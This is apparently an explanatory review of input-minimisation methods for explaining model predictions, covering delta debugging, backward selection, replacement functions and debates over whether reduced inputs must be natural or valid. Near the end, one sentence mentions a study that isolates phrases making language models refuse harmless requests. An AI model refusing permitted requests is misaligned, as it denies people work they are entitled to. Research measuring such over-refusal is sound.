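# Do minimised inputs have to be natural or valid to explain a model's behaviour?

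## How inputs are minimised, and what counts as natural or valid

Input minimisation, or input reduction, is a method of explaining a machine-learning model's output by deleting parts of the input for as long as the output stays the same. The parts that remain, called the reduced input, serve as the explanation because they are enough to produce the output. The method works on any input that divides into parts, such as the words of a sentence, the tokens of a program or the patches of a photograph. In its basic form, it requires running the model many times but no access to the model's internals.

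Reduced inputs often make no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about a passage of text. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They then deleted words from the question, leaving the passage unchanged, until only "did" remained. The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Researchers disagree about what such a reduced input explains, if anything.

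### From crashing programs to model outputs

Minimising inputs comes from software debugging. When a program crashes on a long input that is mostly irrelevant to the crash, the programmer wants to find the part that matters. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search with delta debugging, whose minimising algorithm is called ddmin. They compared it to re-running a plane crash in a simulator and removing things that make no difference to the crash, such as the seats and the coffee machine, until only a test pilot, the wings, the engines, the fuel and the runway are left. In one case, they reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser on printing to the single tag `<SELECT>`.

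Delta debugging uses no knowledge of what the input means. It relies only on an oracle, a test that checks whether a shortened input still produces the behaviour of interest. The oracle might run a program and check that it still crashes, or run a model and check that its output is unchanged. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied delta debugging to neural networks that read source code, with almost no change to the search.

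The same method is now used on large language models. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied ddmin to the worked examples inside a prompt, using six language models and an oracle that checked whether the answer contained the same logical formulas. On average, they could remove 65.3% of the characters. Because a language model may answer differently the second time, they re-ran each apparent success and counted it only if the match repeated. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies the method to the descriptions that determine which skill an AI agent uses for a request. It treats the clauses of a description as the parts, and the oracle checks that the agent still chooses the correct skill.

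The strictness of the oracle affects how far the input shrinks. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 article, Zeller reports an experiment with random characters that crashed the Unix program flex. Minimisation left 2,121 characters when the oracle accepted any crash, and 6,749 when the crash also had to occur at the same place in the program, after the same chain of function calls. A permissive oracle, such as one that compares only a model's final label, can lead the search from the original failure to a different one.

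Programs and models also differ in what they accept. A compiler rejects malformed code, so if the bug lies deep inside the compiler, a candidate that does not parse never reaches it and the oracle returns "no". The reduced program therefore comes out well formed even though nobody required it. *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) describes a small simulated case of this kind, in which deletion by bytes took 111 tests and 103 of the candidates did not compile. An ordinary text classifier returns a label for any string of words, so the oracle does not keep the search away from nonsense.

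### ddmin, step by step

Take a toy sentiment model that outputs "positive" exactly when both "not" and "bad" occur in the text, and give it the eight words "the film was not at all bad really". The output is positive. To find out which words it needed, ddmin applies these rules:

1. Split the input into *n* parts of roughly equal size, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them keeps the output, continue with that part and set *n* back to 2.
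3. Otherwise, test the input with one part deleted, for each part in turn. If a deletion keeps the output, make it permanent and lower *n* by one, though never below 2, so that the parts stay the same size.
4. Otherwise, double *n*, up to the number of words left, and go round again. If every part is already a single word, stop.

On the toy sentence the search runs as follows.

| Words left | *n* | Each part alone | One part deleted |
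|---|---|---|---|
| the film was not at all bad really | 2 | "the film was not", "at all bad really": neither is positive | the same two candidates |
| the film was not at all bad really | 4 | "the film", "was not", "at all", "bad really": none is positive | without "the film": positive |
| was not at all bad really | 3 | no new candidates | without "was not": not positive; without "at all": positive |
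| was not bad really | 2 | no new candidates | no new candidates |
| was not bad really | 4 | "was", "not", "bad", "really": none is positive | without "was": positive |
| not bad really | 3 | no new candidates | without "not" or without "bad": not positive; without "really": positive |
| not bad | 2 | no new candidates | no new candidates; stop |

The result is "not bad", after 15 different tests. Trying every selection of the eight words, except all or none of them, would have taken 254. Zeller's worst-case bound is *n*² + 3*n* tests, where *n* now stands for the number of elements in the original input. For eight words, that is 88 tests. The search is fast when it can remove large chunks early and slow when the needed parts are scattered.

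### Why the result may not be the smallest

The algorithm stops only once it has established that no single remaining element can be removed. Zeller and Hildebrandt call such a result 1-minimal, meaning that for every element *i* in the remaining set *c*, the oracle returns "no" for *c* without *i*. A global minimum must meet the stricter condition that no smaller selection from the original input keeps the output. If the oracle is the only source of information, finding a global minimum can require testing all 2ⁿ selections from an input of *n* elements, which is infeasible even for a hundred words.

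The two can differ when parts depend on each other. Suppose the toy model also does not output "positive" whenever the brackets in a text do not match. Then "(not bad)" is 1-minimal, counting each bracket as an element, because deleting either bracket alone changes the output. Deleting both would preserve the output, but ddmin never tries this because the two brackets are not in the same chunk. The gap can be very large in real code. Kumbhakern and Gopinath ran delta debugging by bytes on a 95.4 KiB program that crashes the GCC compiler, and after 232,803 tests it stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace. None of those bytes could be deleted alone. Their own tool, which infers words and matching brackets from the oracle's results and deletes them as units, reduced the program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

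This problem does not arise if the oracle is monotone, meaning that putting parts back into an input that passes never makes it fail. In that case, no smaller selection of parts from a 1-minimal result can pass. *SkillReducer* includes this assumption in its description of ddmin. The assumption is doubtful for sentiment models, where putting back a single "not" can reverse the output.

Even with a monotone oracle, one input can have several 1-minimal results. If the toy model also outputs "positive" whenever "superb" occurs, then "superb" and "not bad" are both 1-minimal for the review "not bad, superb", and the order of deletion determines which one the search returns. The Mozilla page likewise contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and ddmin returned one. A reduced input therefore shows that one set of parts was enough, but not whether other sets would have been enough too.

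### Backward selection and sufficient input subsets

The other main procedure, backward selection, uses the model's confidence as well as its label. It removes the least important feature, recomputes the importance of those that remain, and repeats. Feng and colleagues define the importance of a word as the confidence the model loses when that word goes:

*g*(*xᵢ* | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ)

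Here *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to its original label *y* on the input *x*, and *x*₋ᵢ is the input without word *i*. They kept removing the word with the lowest importance until removing any more would have changed the label. On the toy sentence, six of the words have importance zero, so they go first and "not bad" is left again.

Computing *g* exactly takes one run of the model per word at every step. Feng and colleagues instead estimated all the values at once from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that encode each word. This shortcut requires access to the model's internals. To find the shortest remnants, they also added a beam search, which follows up to five of the least important words at each step instead of only one. The search often ended with several remnants of the same minimum length.

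A masked form of backward selection comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. Nothing disappears from the input here; a blank value covers each feature that the procedure has dropped. Write *S* for a set of features and *x_S* for the input with everything outside *S* masked. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set *S* for which

*f*(*x_S*) ≥ *τ*

where *f* is the model's score for the decision and *τ* is a threshold fixed in advance, for instance a probability of 0.9. The procedure masks the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least, and goes on until every feature is masked. Then it works backwards, restoring features from the last masked to the first, and stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

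The search keeps masking features until none are left because the score need not fall steadily. It might drop below the threshold with twenty words left and climb back above it with five, and a search that stopped at the first drop would miss the five-word set. The returned set is 1-minimal in the sense above, meaning that masking any one of its features takes the score below *τ*.

Carter and colleagues also address cases where more than one subset is sufficient. After finding one subset, they mask it and repeat the search on the remaining features until those features can no longer reach the threshold. This produces a collection of non-overlapping subsets, each sufficient by itself. The number of model runs grows with *p*²*k* for *k* subsets among *p* features. If the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing, on the reasoning that a default decision can't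 be attributed to any particular feature. Other authors have defined sufficiency more strictly by letting the features outside *S* vary, whereas Carter and colleagues hold them at one blank value.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Every method that removes features has a replacement function, which is the rule for what goes in their place. A deleted word can be replaced with nothing, since the result is just a shorter sentence, but many image models cannot process a photograph with a hole in it, so for those models a deleted patch has to be filled with something.

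*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. The simplest replace the removed features with a fixed value *r*, such as zero, a shade of grey or the feature's average in the data, and compute *f*(*x_S*, *r*), where *x_S* is the features kept. Other methods blur the removed region of an image or fill it with plausible content from a generative model. Others average the model's output over many possible values for the removed features, weighted by how likely each is given the features kept. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of not knowing a value, but it is hard to compute. Blurring does not fully remove a feature by the paper's definition, since a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain.

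No fixed value is neutral for every model. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. The black squares themselves influenced the output, and the network labelled the image "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which patches were black. A vision transformer handles an image as a collection of patches tagged with their positions, so the researchers could drop patches outright. Its label then stayed at "flatworm" or changed to something close, such as "sea slug". What counts as removal therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the kind of data.

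Words can be deleted from a text, but deletion joins the words on either side, so "not at all bad" becomes "not bad". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared deletion with four alternatives: replacing the word with a special mask token, setting its numerical encoding to zero, stopping the network from attending to it, and averaging over words that a language model would fill in. For tables of numbers, the usual stand-in is a column's average. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, used this, along with black patches for images and a placeholder word for text. They note that such substitutes often take the input outside anything the model saw in training. Carter and colleagues preferred averages to zeros because zeros affected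 the predictions more.

### Valid, natural and in-distribution

Complaints that a reduced input is "not a real input" can mean at least three things. An input is valid if it obeys the formal rules of its kind, as a program does when it parses. It is natural if it looks like what people write, photograph or record. It is in-distribution if it is likely under the distribution of the model's training data, and out-of-distribution, or off-distribution, otherwise. Only the last property depends on the model, so the same input can be in-distribution for one model and off-distribution for another.

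A valid input can still be unnatural. Rabin and colleagues reduced an Android method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` while Code2Vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its code, kept predicting `onCreate`. The result parses as Java, which Code2Vec requires, but no programmer would write it. Validity is also a matter of degree, because this line is grammatical but a compiler would reject it unless other code defined the types `d` and `u`.

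People often break grammatical rules. One of the unreduced sentences in Feng and colleagues' experiments is "Two man is dancing on the street". It comes from SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for testing inference, which also supplied the model's training data. The sentence is natural but is not valid English.

An input can also be in-distribution without being natural. Hase and colleagues trained models on extra copies of each text with between 50% and 95% of the tokens removed at random. A sentence made up mostly of gaps is in-distribution for such a model, though nobody writes that way. They also imagine a sentiment model trained only on single words from a dictionary. An ordinary film review would be natural and valid but out-of-distribution for that model.

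Validity rules out almost no images, because any grid of pixel values in the right range displays as a picture. The blacked-out flatworm is a valid image, but it is unnatural and outside the training distribution. Validity matters much more for programs, since a model that needs a parsed program cannot run on a broken one. Whether an input falls within the training distribution can depend on the model. "Not bad" is good English and a natural short review, but a model trained only on long reviews may never have seen an input of two words.

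Rabin and colleagues argue that a reduced input need not be natural, or for some tasks even valid, to explain a model's behaviour, because an input that preserves the output can still show which features the model relies on. Feng and colleagues regard nonsensical reduced inputs as a symptom of a fault in the model, which stays confident on inputs that give no basis for an answer. Hase and colleagues argue that the model must have been trained on reduced inputs of the same kind, since otherwise the explanation partly reflects accidents such as the network's random initial weights.

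## The case that reduced inputs can be informative without being natural

Rabin and colleagues, the main source for this view, write that the reductions made by their tool, SIVAND, "in no way require the inputs to remain natural" or, for some tasks, valid. If deleting a line leaves the model's output unchanged, the model did not need that line, however odd the remaining text looks to a programmer. Requiring reduced inputs to stay readable would keep unneeded lines in the explanation and make the model seem to depend on them.

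### The SIVAND experiments

Rabin and colleagues tested four networks on two tasks. Two of them, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predict the name of a Java method from paths through the syntax tree, the branching structure a parser builds from a program, so they need code that parses. For these two networks, SIVAND discarded every candidate that broke Java's grammar.

The other task was to find variable misuse, where a programmer has used the wrong variable in a Python function. The network must point to the mistake and to the variable that belongs there. Rabin and colleagues used a recurrent network (RNN), which processes tokens in order, and a Transformer, which relates every token to all the others. Both accept any sequence of tokens, so SIVAND only had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since those are the possible answers. The claim that inputs need not stay valid therefore depends on the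 variable-misuse results alone.

The main results cover 1,000 correctly named methods and 2,000 Python functions that the RNN and the Transformer both judged correctly. Half of the Python functions contained an artificial bug.

| Network | Task | Average reduction | Remaining tokens that also had high attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | method names | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Code2Seq | method names | 61.2% | 72.6% |
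| RNN | variable misuse | 93.6% | no attention mechanism |
| Transformer | variable misuse | 89.4% | 85.9% |

Each reduction is a share of the tokens that SIVAND could remove. For variable misuse, those tokens exclude the variable names, so the 94% reduction would be smaller as a share of the whole function. When every token is counted, the reduced programs were roughly two to five times shorter than the originals. Longer programs shrank by a larger share, perhaps because they contain more redundancy. Besides the variable names, the RNN typically needed only a few tokens.

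Rabin and colleagues report that the models' confidence barely changed even when SIVAND removed as much as 90% of the tokens. Confidence was almost 100% on most of the original programs. For Code2Vec and Code2Seq, and less clearly for the Transformer, it often stayed high until one more deletion changed the prediction. The search partly explains this, because it rejects every candidate that changes the prediction. But it doesn't otherwise require a minimum confidence, and the final confidence had little to do with how much of the program was removed.

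The networks also needed about as much of a program for correct predictions as for wrong ones. SIVAND removed 62.9% of the input on average when the prediction was correct and 64.8% when it was wrong, so the length of a reduced input did not indicate whether the prediction was wrong. These averages cover all four networks and are probably shares of all tokens, which would explain why they are lower than the table suggests.

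For Code2Vec, SIVAND tried an average of about 351 candidates per method. About 314 of them didn't parse, and only three of the other 37 changed the prediction. This is good evidence that Code2Vec tolerates badly damaged code. But some of the remaining tokens, such as a bracket or a stub of a return type, may be there because the code wouldn't parse without them, rather than because the network needed them.

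The last column of the table compares SIVAND with attention, which some networks use to give more weight to certain parts of the input. For each reduced program with *k* tokens, Rabin and colleagues took the *k* tokens with the highest attention in the original program and counted how many were also in the reduced one. They summarise the overlap as 60% to 80%, although their average for the Transformer is higher. This is weak evidence that the tokens left after deletion are not arbitrary. Some of the Transformer's overlap may come from the variable names, which SIVAND had to keep. Rabin and colleagues also remark that Code2Vec's attention correlates poorly with the tokens its predictions depend on, so attention is not an independent standard for which tokens matter.

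### The `onCreate` example

In Android apps, a method called `onCreate` sets up a screen. The method in this example takes a parameter called `savedInstanceState`, passes it to `super.onCreate`, and then calls `setContentView` to display a layout. A programmer guessing the method's name would have several clues. The parameter and the layout call are typical of Android. `super` shows that the method extends one in a parent class, and such methods usually call the parent's method of the same name. The programmer could also just copy the name from `super.onCreate`.

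Code2Vec predicted `onCreate` with a score of 1.0. SIVAND then deleted single characters and groups of characters, with these intermediate results:

| Step | Score | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | the original |
| 7 | 1.0 | `@Override`, `public` and the name of the layout are gone |
| 10 | 0.99 | `super` is now `s` |
| 13 | 0.98 | `setContentView` is now `View` |
| 15 | 0.62 | `View` is gone, but its argument `(s)` is still there |
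| 18 | 0.46 | `(s)` is gone, and `void` is now `id` |
| 27 | 0.86 | only the inner call and its argument `e` remain in the body |
| 29 | 0.79 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` |

Rabin and colleagues infer that Code2Vec needed another call named `onCreate`, but not the Android clues or the sign of inheritance, since removing those barely affected the prediction. They call this a shortcut because the network can find the name in the body without working out what the method does. The original method could not have shown this, because all the clues were present and pointed to the same name.

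The score drops from 0.98 to 0.62 around the point where the last piece of `setContentView` disappears, then recovers to 0.86 after further deletions. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the code was becoming irregular. If so, the network was still somewhat sensitive to how natural its input looked, even though its prediction stayed the same.

They qualify the claim that the networks are indifferent to naturalness. They think the networks ignore "macro-level naturalness", the overall structure and completeness of a function, but still respond to small natural patterns inside it. In one example, a Python function passed the variable `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`. The RNN's reduced version kept mainly the faulty call. The Transformer's version kept a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`, which is suspicious because the function has already used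 the variable. A programmer could cite either clue to explain the bug. Both reduced versions are harder to read than the original, but they show that the two networks found the same mistake in different ways. This difference also fits their designs, since RNNs depend more on neighbouring tokens than Transformers do.

Other methods support the finding that code models depend on simple patterns. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) separated the features that determine a prediction from the rest of the program for four models, including Code2Vec and CodeBERT, a Transformer trained on both code and English. The determining features were simple properties of syntax or wording, such as the names of variables and functions. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (2023), which used delta debugging, found that CodeBERT relied more on individual tokens, while Code2Vec was more susceptible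 to distractors, tokens that affect a model's confidence in its prediction.

### Why an explanation should not have to look sensible

A model may rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, and a faithful explanation has to include those patterns. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found image classifiers that stayed confident on scattered pixels with no visible meaning. They argue against responding to such inputs by building methods that prefer explanations people find plausible. A method biased towards human expectations will show something other than what the model relies on, and its users may conclude that the model works as intended.

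One cancer classifier relied on rulers in photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. An explanation method that favoured regions that look medically relevant would highlight the lesion, and a doctor would have no reason to doubt the classifier. A method without that preference could reveal that the ruler alone was enough for the classifier to predict cancer. Requiring explanations to look sensible does the most harm when the model is bad, because it hides the behaviour the user needs to know about.

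Human expectations may be a poor guide to code models too. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, looked for small sets of input tokens from which a model still predicts the same next token. Their method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever token most raises the probability of that prediction. They first trained the models on partial inputs so that such inputs would be familiar. They then asked 37 students and researchers which tokens had led to selected outputs. Agreement, the number of tokens chosen by both the method and the participants divided by the number chosen by either, was 0.074 for completing Python code and 0.306 for writing Java tests. The Python model relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on program logic such as conditions.

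With agreement this low, an explanation built to satisfy those 37 people would have included mostly different tokens. This does not prove that the machine-made explanations are right.

But Carter and colleagues' argument is only that a faithful method must return nonsense if the model relies on nonsense. A method that returns nonsense may still be unfaithful, because the deletions themselves could have produced the strange result. The argument removes plausibility as a test of explanations without providing another. It also does not address Hase and colleagues' requirement that the model should have been trained on reduced inputs, which applies regardless of how sensible those inputs look.

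Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) shared this interest in shortcuts but insisted on valid code. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, they independently applied delta debugging to networks that detect security bugs. They passed only compilable programs to the networks, arguing that it is "unfair to abuse the model by throwing random code at it". Their average reductions were smaller, between 39% and 46%. Often the network still reported a bug when the reduced program no longer contained it. On a synthetic dataset of buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, the networks detected at least 95% of the bugs. Counting only detections where the reduced program still contained the bug lowered the figure to around 60%.

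Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, found similar behaviour in five vulnerability detectors by editing the code to remove the vulnerability. On average, the detectors still labelled the code "vulnerable" after about 84% of these edits. Shortcuts therefore also appear when the code is not broken. This makes the conclusion of Rabin and colleagues more credible, but it weakens the case that they needed invalid inputs to reach it. Allowing invalid inputs does leave a shorter remnant, and the search does not have to stop when the code no longer compiles.

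### Spread-out features and competing explanations

Rabin and colleagues describe SIVAND as an extractive method, meaning that it picks out part of the input and leaves people to work out why that part matters. They expect this to work when a prediction depends on a few uncorrelated features. A model might instead judge a program by its number of lines. No particular token would then be responsible, and the program might hardly shrink. If it did shrink, a reader looking at the surviving tokens might not realise that the number of lines mattered.

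Correlated features cause a different problem, which appears in their own example of a method called `main`. Java programs start in a method with this name, whose parameter is usually called `args`. Code2Vec predicted the name correctly. A search that deletes whole nodes of the syntax tree reduces the method to `void f (String args) {}`, where `f` stands in for the name to predict. The body is empty, so the explanation seems to be the method's signature and the name of its parameter. A search that deletes characters produces `d f(Sg[]r){em.s(C.D,"");Main(r);}`, where `args` has shrunk to `r` and the most obvious clue is a call to `Main` in the body.

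Rabin and colleagues call the two results complementary, and in one sense they are, because each shows a set of clues that is enough for the prediction, and neither set contains the other's main clue. But someone who had run only the character search might have concluded that Code2Vec copies a similar name from the body, as it seemed to do with `onCreate`, while someone who had run only the tree search might have concluded that it recognises the usual signature of a `main` method. Their conclusion would have depended on the choice of unit, which has nothing to do with the model. The `onCreate` result also came from deleting characters, so it too may show only one of several sufficient patterns.

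This doesn't undermine the view if a reduced input is taken to show only that its features were enough for the prediction, but it is a problem for the stronger claim that those features are the reason for the prediction. Rabin and colleagues sometimes move from the weaker claim to the stronger one, for example when they say that the networks focus overwhelmingly on small syntactic patterns.

How often features are spread out probably depends on the model and the task. Khati and colleagues found that single tokens had very little influence on their Python model, with typical median scores below 0.012. They concluded that its output arises from the context as a whole, and clear patterns appeared only when they grouped tokens into categories such as loops and conditions. A short list of surviving tokens would explain little about such a model. In *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language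 Models for Program Generation* (2023), by contrast, removing one important token from each input reduced the performance of CodeT5+, a code-generation model, from 15.2% to 9.19%.

### From the small models of 2021 to language models

The networks in the SIVAND experiments were small (the Transformer had six layers), and each had learned a single task. Rabin and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other models, and they suggest that training on many tasks might discourage shortcuts. Large language models are a rough test of that suggestion because they are trained on a wide range of text and code.

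The closest recent counterpart is the prompt study by Alfageeh and colleagues, which shares an author with the SIVAND paper. They reduced a prompt rather than a program, so the study is not a direct repetition. The models translated requests for Python functions into logical formulas. The study used only one set of worked examples, 1,749 characters long, with two runs per model. The share of characters that ddmin removed ranged from 38% to 87%.

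The largest reductions came from the two largest models. Llama-3.3-70B could do without 86% of the characters on average, compared with 52% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Size was not the only factor, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model allowed less reduction than the 8-billion-parameter one. The search removed 73% of the notes about how one request related to the previous one, but only 43% of the labels that identified each request. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on an example's logical structure than on its prose. As in the SIVAND result, local structure survived although the text as a whole was no longer coherent.

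They also tested whether the reduced prompts work for other models, which the SIVAND experiments did not do. With the models' random variation turned off, 22 of 30 transfers to another model produced usable formulas, and those matched the expected answer 78% of the time on average. The shortest prompts did worst. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt, at about 29 tokens, had an average success rate below 50% on other models, and one of about 63 tokens from a Qwen model failed on all of them. This is not a problem if the aim is to explain one particular model, but the most extreme reductions may reflect that model's quirks more than what the task requires.

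Studies aimed at reducing computation also show that models tolerate unnatural code. In *LEANCODE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed half of the tokens from Java code, choosing those with the lowest average attention in similar statements. The performance of CodeBERT and CodeT5 fell by at most 5.5% on code search and 11% on writing summaries. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) reports that removing formatting shortened the input to language models that fill in missing code by 24.6%, with minimal effect on performance. These results are averages over many programs, so they show that much of the input is dispensable, but not which tokens any single answer needed. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get that finer detail by using delta debugging to isolate the phrases that make language models refuse harmless requests.

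The shortcut SIVAND found in Code2Vec, a reliance on names, also appears in larger models when the code stays valid. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions consistently, so that each program still did the same thing. Some programs received neutral names such as `var0`, and others received misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The models then had to decide whether a description matched the code. GPT-4o-mini was right 88% of the time with the original names, 80% with neutral names and 68% with misleading ones. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also did best with the original names and worst with the misleading ones. These 2024 models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, but they are much larger than Code2Vec and were trained far more broadly.

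Names did not always matter. Shen and colleagues also asked models for the type of a variable, such as number or text, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and in no consistent direction. Reliance on names therefore depends on what other information the task provides, and a shortcut found in one task may not apply to another.

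Another of their tests bears directly on the `onCreate` inference. It gave models a program and two descriptions, one of that program and one of the program that supplied the misleading names, and asked them to choose the right one. GPT-4o-mini scored 99% both with the original names and with neutral names, so it did not need the information in the names. But its score fell to 76% with misleading names, so names could still influence its answers. Similarly, SIVAND showed that Code2Vec could predict `onCreate` without the call to `setContentView`, but Code2Vec may still have used that call when it processed the full method.

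## The case that nonsensical reduced inputs expose a fault in the model

Feng et al. take a position between those of Rabin et al. and Hase et al. They think a nonsensical reduced input shows that the model stays confident when it has no basis for an answer, but not why it gave its original answer. They compare such inputs to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong.

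### What people make of the reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues studied three tasks in which the input has two parts, and they shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. They shortened the question in both tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the second sentence.

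Backward selection reduced the input text to an average of 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

They then tested whether people could answer from the same fragments. For each task, they took 200 examples the model had got right and gave one group of crowd workers the originals and another group the reduced versions. They also showed workers each original with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by random deletion, and asked which of the two they preferred.

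| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

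Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information for any reasonable answer and look almost random to people. The evidence is strong for SQuAD and for SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. It is weaker for contradictions, where workers were right 60.6% of the time and guessing would give about 33%. One example suggests why. The model labelled "a man is sleeping" a contradiction of a sentence describing a man with his mouth open, adjusting dials. The reduced input was "sleeping", which most readers would also take as a contradiction.

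Feng and colleagues also gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes to a network with a different architecture, which chose the same label as the original model 81.3% of the time. The confident answers were therefore not just a quirk of one network. The two networks might share a fault, or the fragments might contain real clues to the label. Feng and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly shortened sentences, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

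### The "Broncos" question

In one SQuAD passage, two American football teams are preparing for the Super Bowl, the Panthers at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos practised, and it gave the same answer at every step of the reduction. The model gives separate confidence values for where the answer starts and ends.

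| Question | Start | End | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
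| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | stop |

The first deletion makes the question unanswerable, because nobody can tell which team it is about. The model's confidence hardly changes, dropping only when "Where" is deleted, so its confidence is lowest on the final fragment.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for putting high probability on the correct answer to well-formed questions, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about malformed ones. Because the model stayed confident without "Broncos", the search treated the word as unimportant, and later deletions turned the question into nonsense. Feng and colleagues call the fragments "rubbish examples", a term from research on image classifiers for inputs that a person would assign to no class but a model classifies confidently.

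The first deletion does help explain the original answer, because it shows that the model could find "Stanford University" without knowing the team. A simple importance ranking of the words in the full question would also have shown this by giving "Broncos" a low score. Feng and colleagues see the low score as a failure of the model, not of the ranking.

But overconfidence may not fully explain this result. The passage uses the verb "practiced" only for the Broncos, so a model that matched "where" and "practice" with "practiced at" would answer "Stanford University" whichever team the question named. Such a shortcut, of the kind Rabin and colleagues describe, would also explain the high confidence. One could test this by asking where the Panthers practised. If the model still answered "Stanford University", it was probably ignoring the team's name in the original question too. As with `onCreate`,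 deletion alone can't show whether the model used the name when it was there.

### Importance rankings that shift

Feng and colleagues' other diagnosis is that the importance of the remaining words can change sharply after each deletion. In one example, a passage describes a coffee company winning a free advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks, and the question asks which company won. After the search deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word left. After it also deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word and was deleted next, while the model's answer stayed the same.

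A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write *f*(*x*) for the confidence in the original answer and, as before, *g* for a word's importance, the confidence lost when that word goes. When word *i* goes, the importance of another word *j* falls by

*g*(*xⱼ* | *x*) − *g*(*xⱼ* | *x*₋ᵢ) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ⱼ) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ) + *f*(*x*₋ᵢⱼ)

where *x*₋ᵢⱼ is the input without either word. If each word simply added a fixed amount of confidence, the right-hand side would be zero and the ranking would never change. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, so the result can be large even when deleting word *i* alone makes almost no difference to the confidence. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that a small change to the input leaves the output alone but changes its explanation.

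The surviving words may not explain the original answer, even if the model's confidence is reasonable. Each deletion depends on the latest ranking, so a word that mattered a great deal in the full question can be deleted halfway through. Other words may survive only because they became more important as the text around them was removed. Delta debugging uses no rankings, but it also tests each deletion on whatever text is left, so interactions between words can affect its results too.

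### Training the model to be uncertain

If overconfidence is the problem, training the model to be unsure about reduced inputs should help. Feng and colleagues generated reduced versions of all their training examples and then trained the existing models further to maximise

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x̃*))

The first sum covers ordinary examples and is higher when the model gives the correct answers more probability. The second covers the reduced inputs, written *x̃*. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The number *λ* sets the weight of the second sum and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

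Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, and on SQuAD it rose from 77.4 to 78.0. Reduced inputs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA. The question about Tesla and Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence on the reduced version was 0.52 instead of 0.91.

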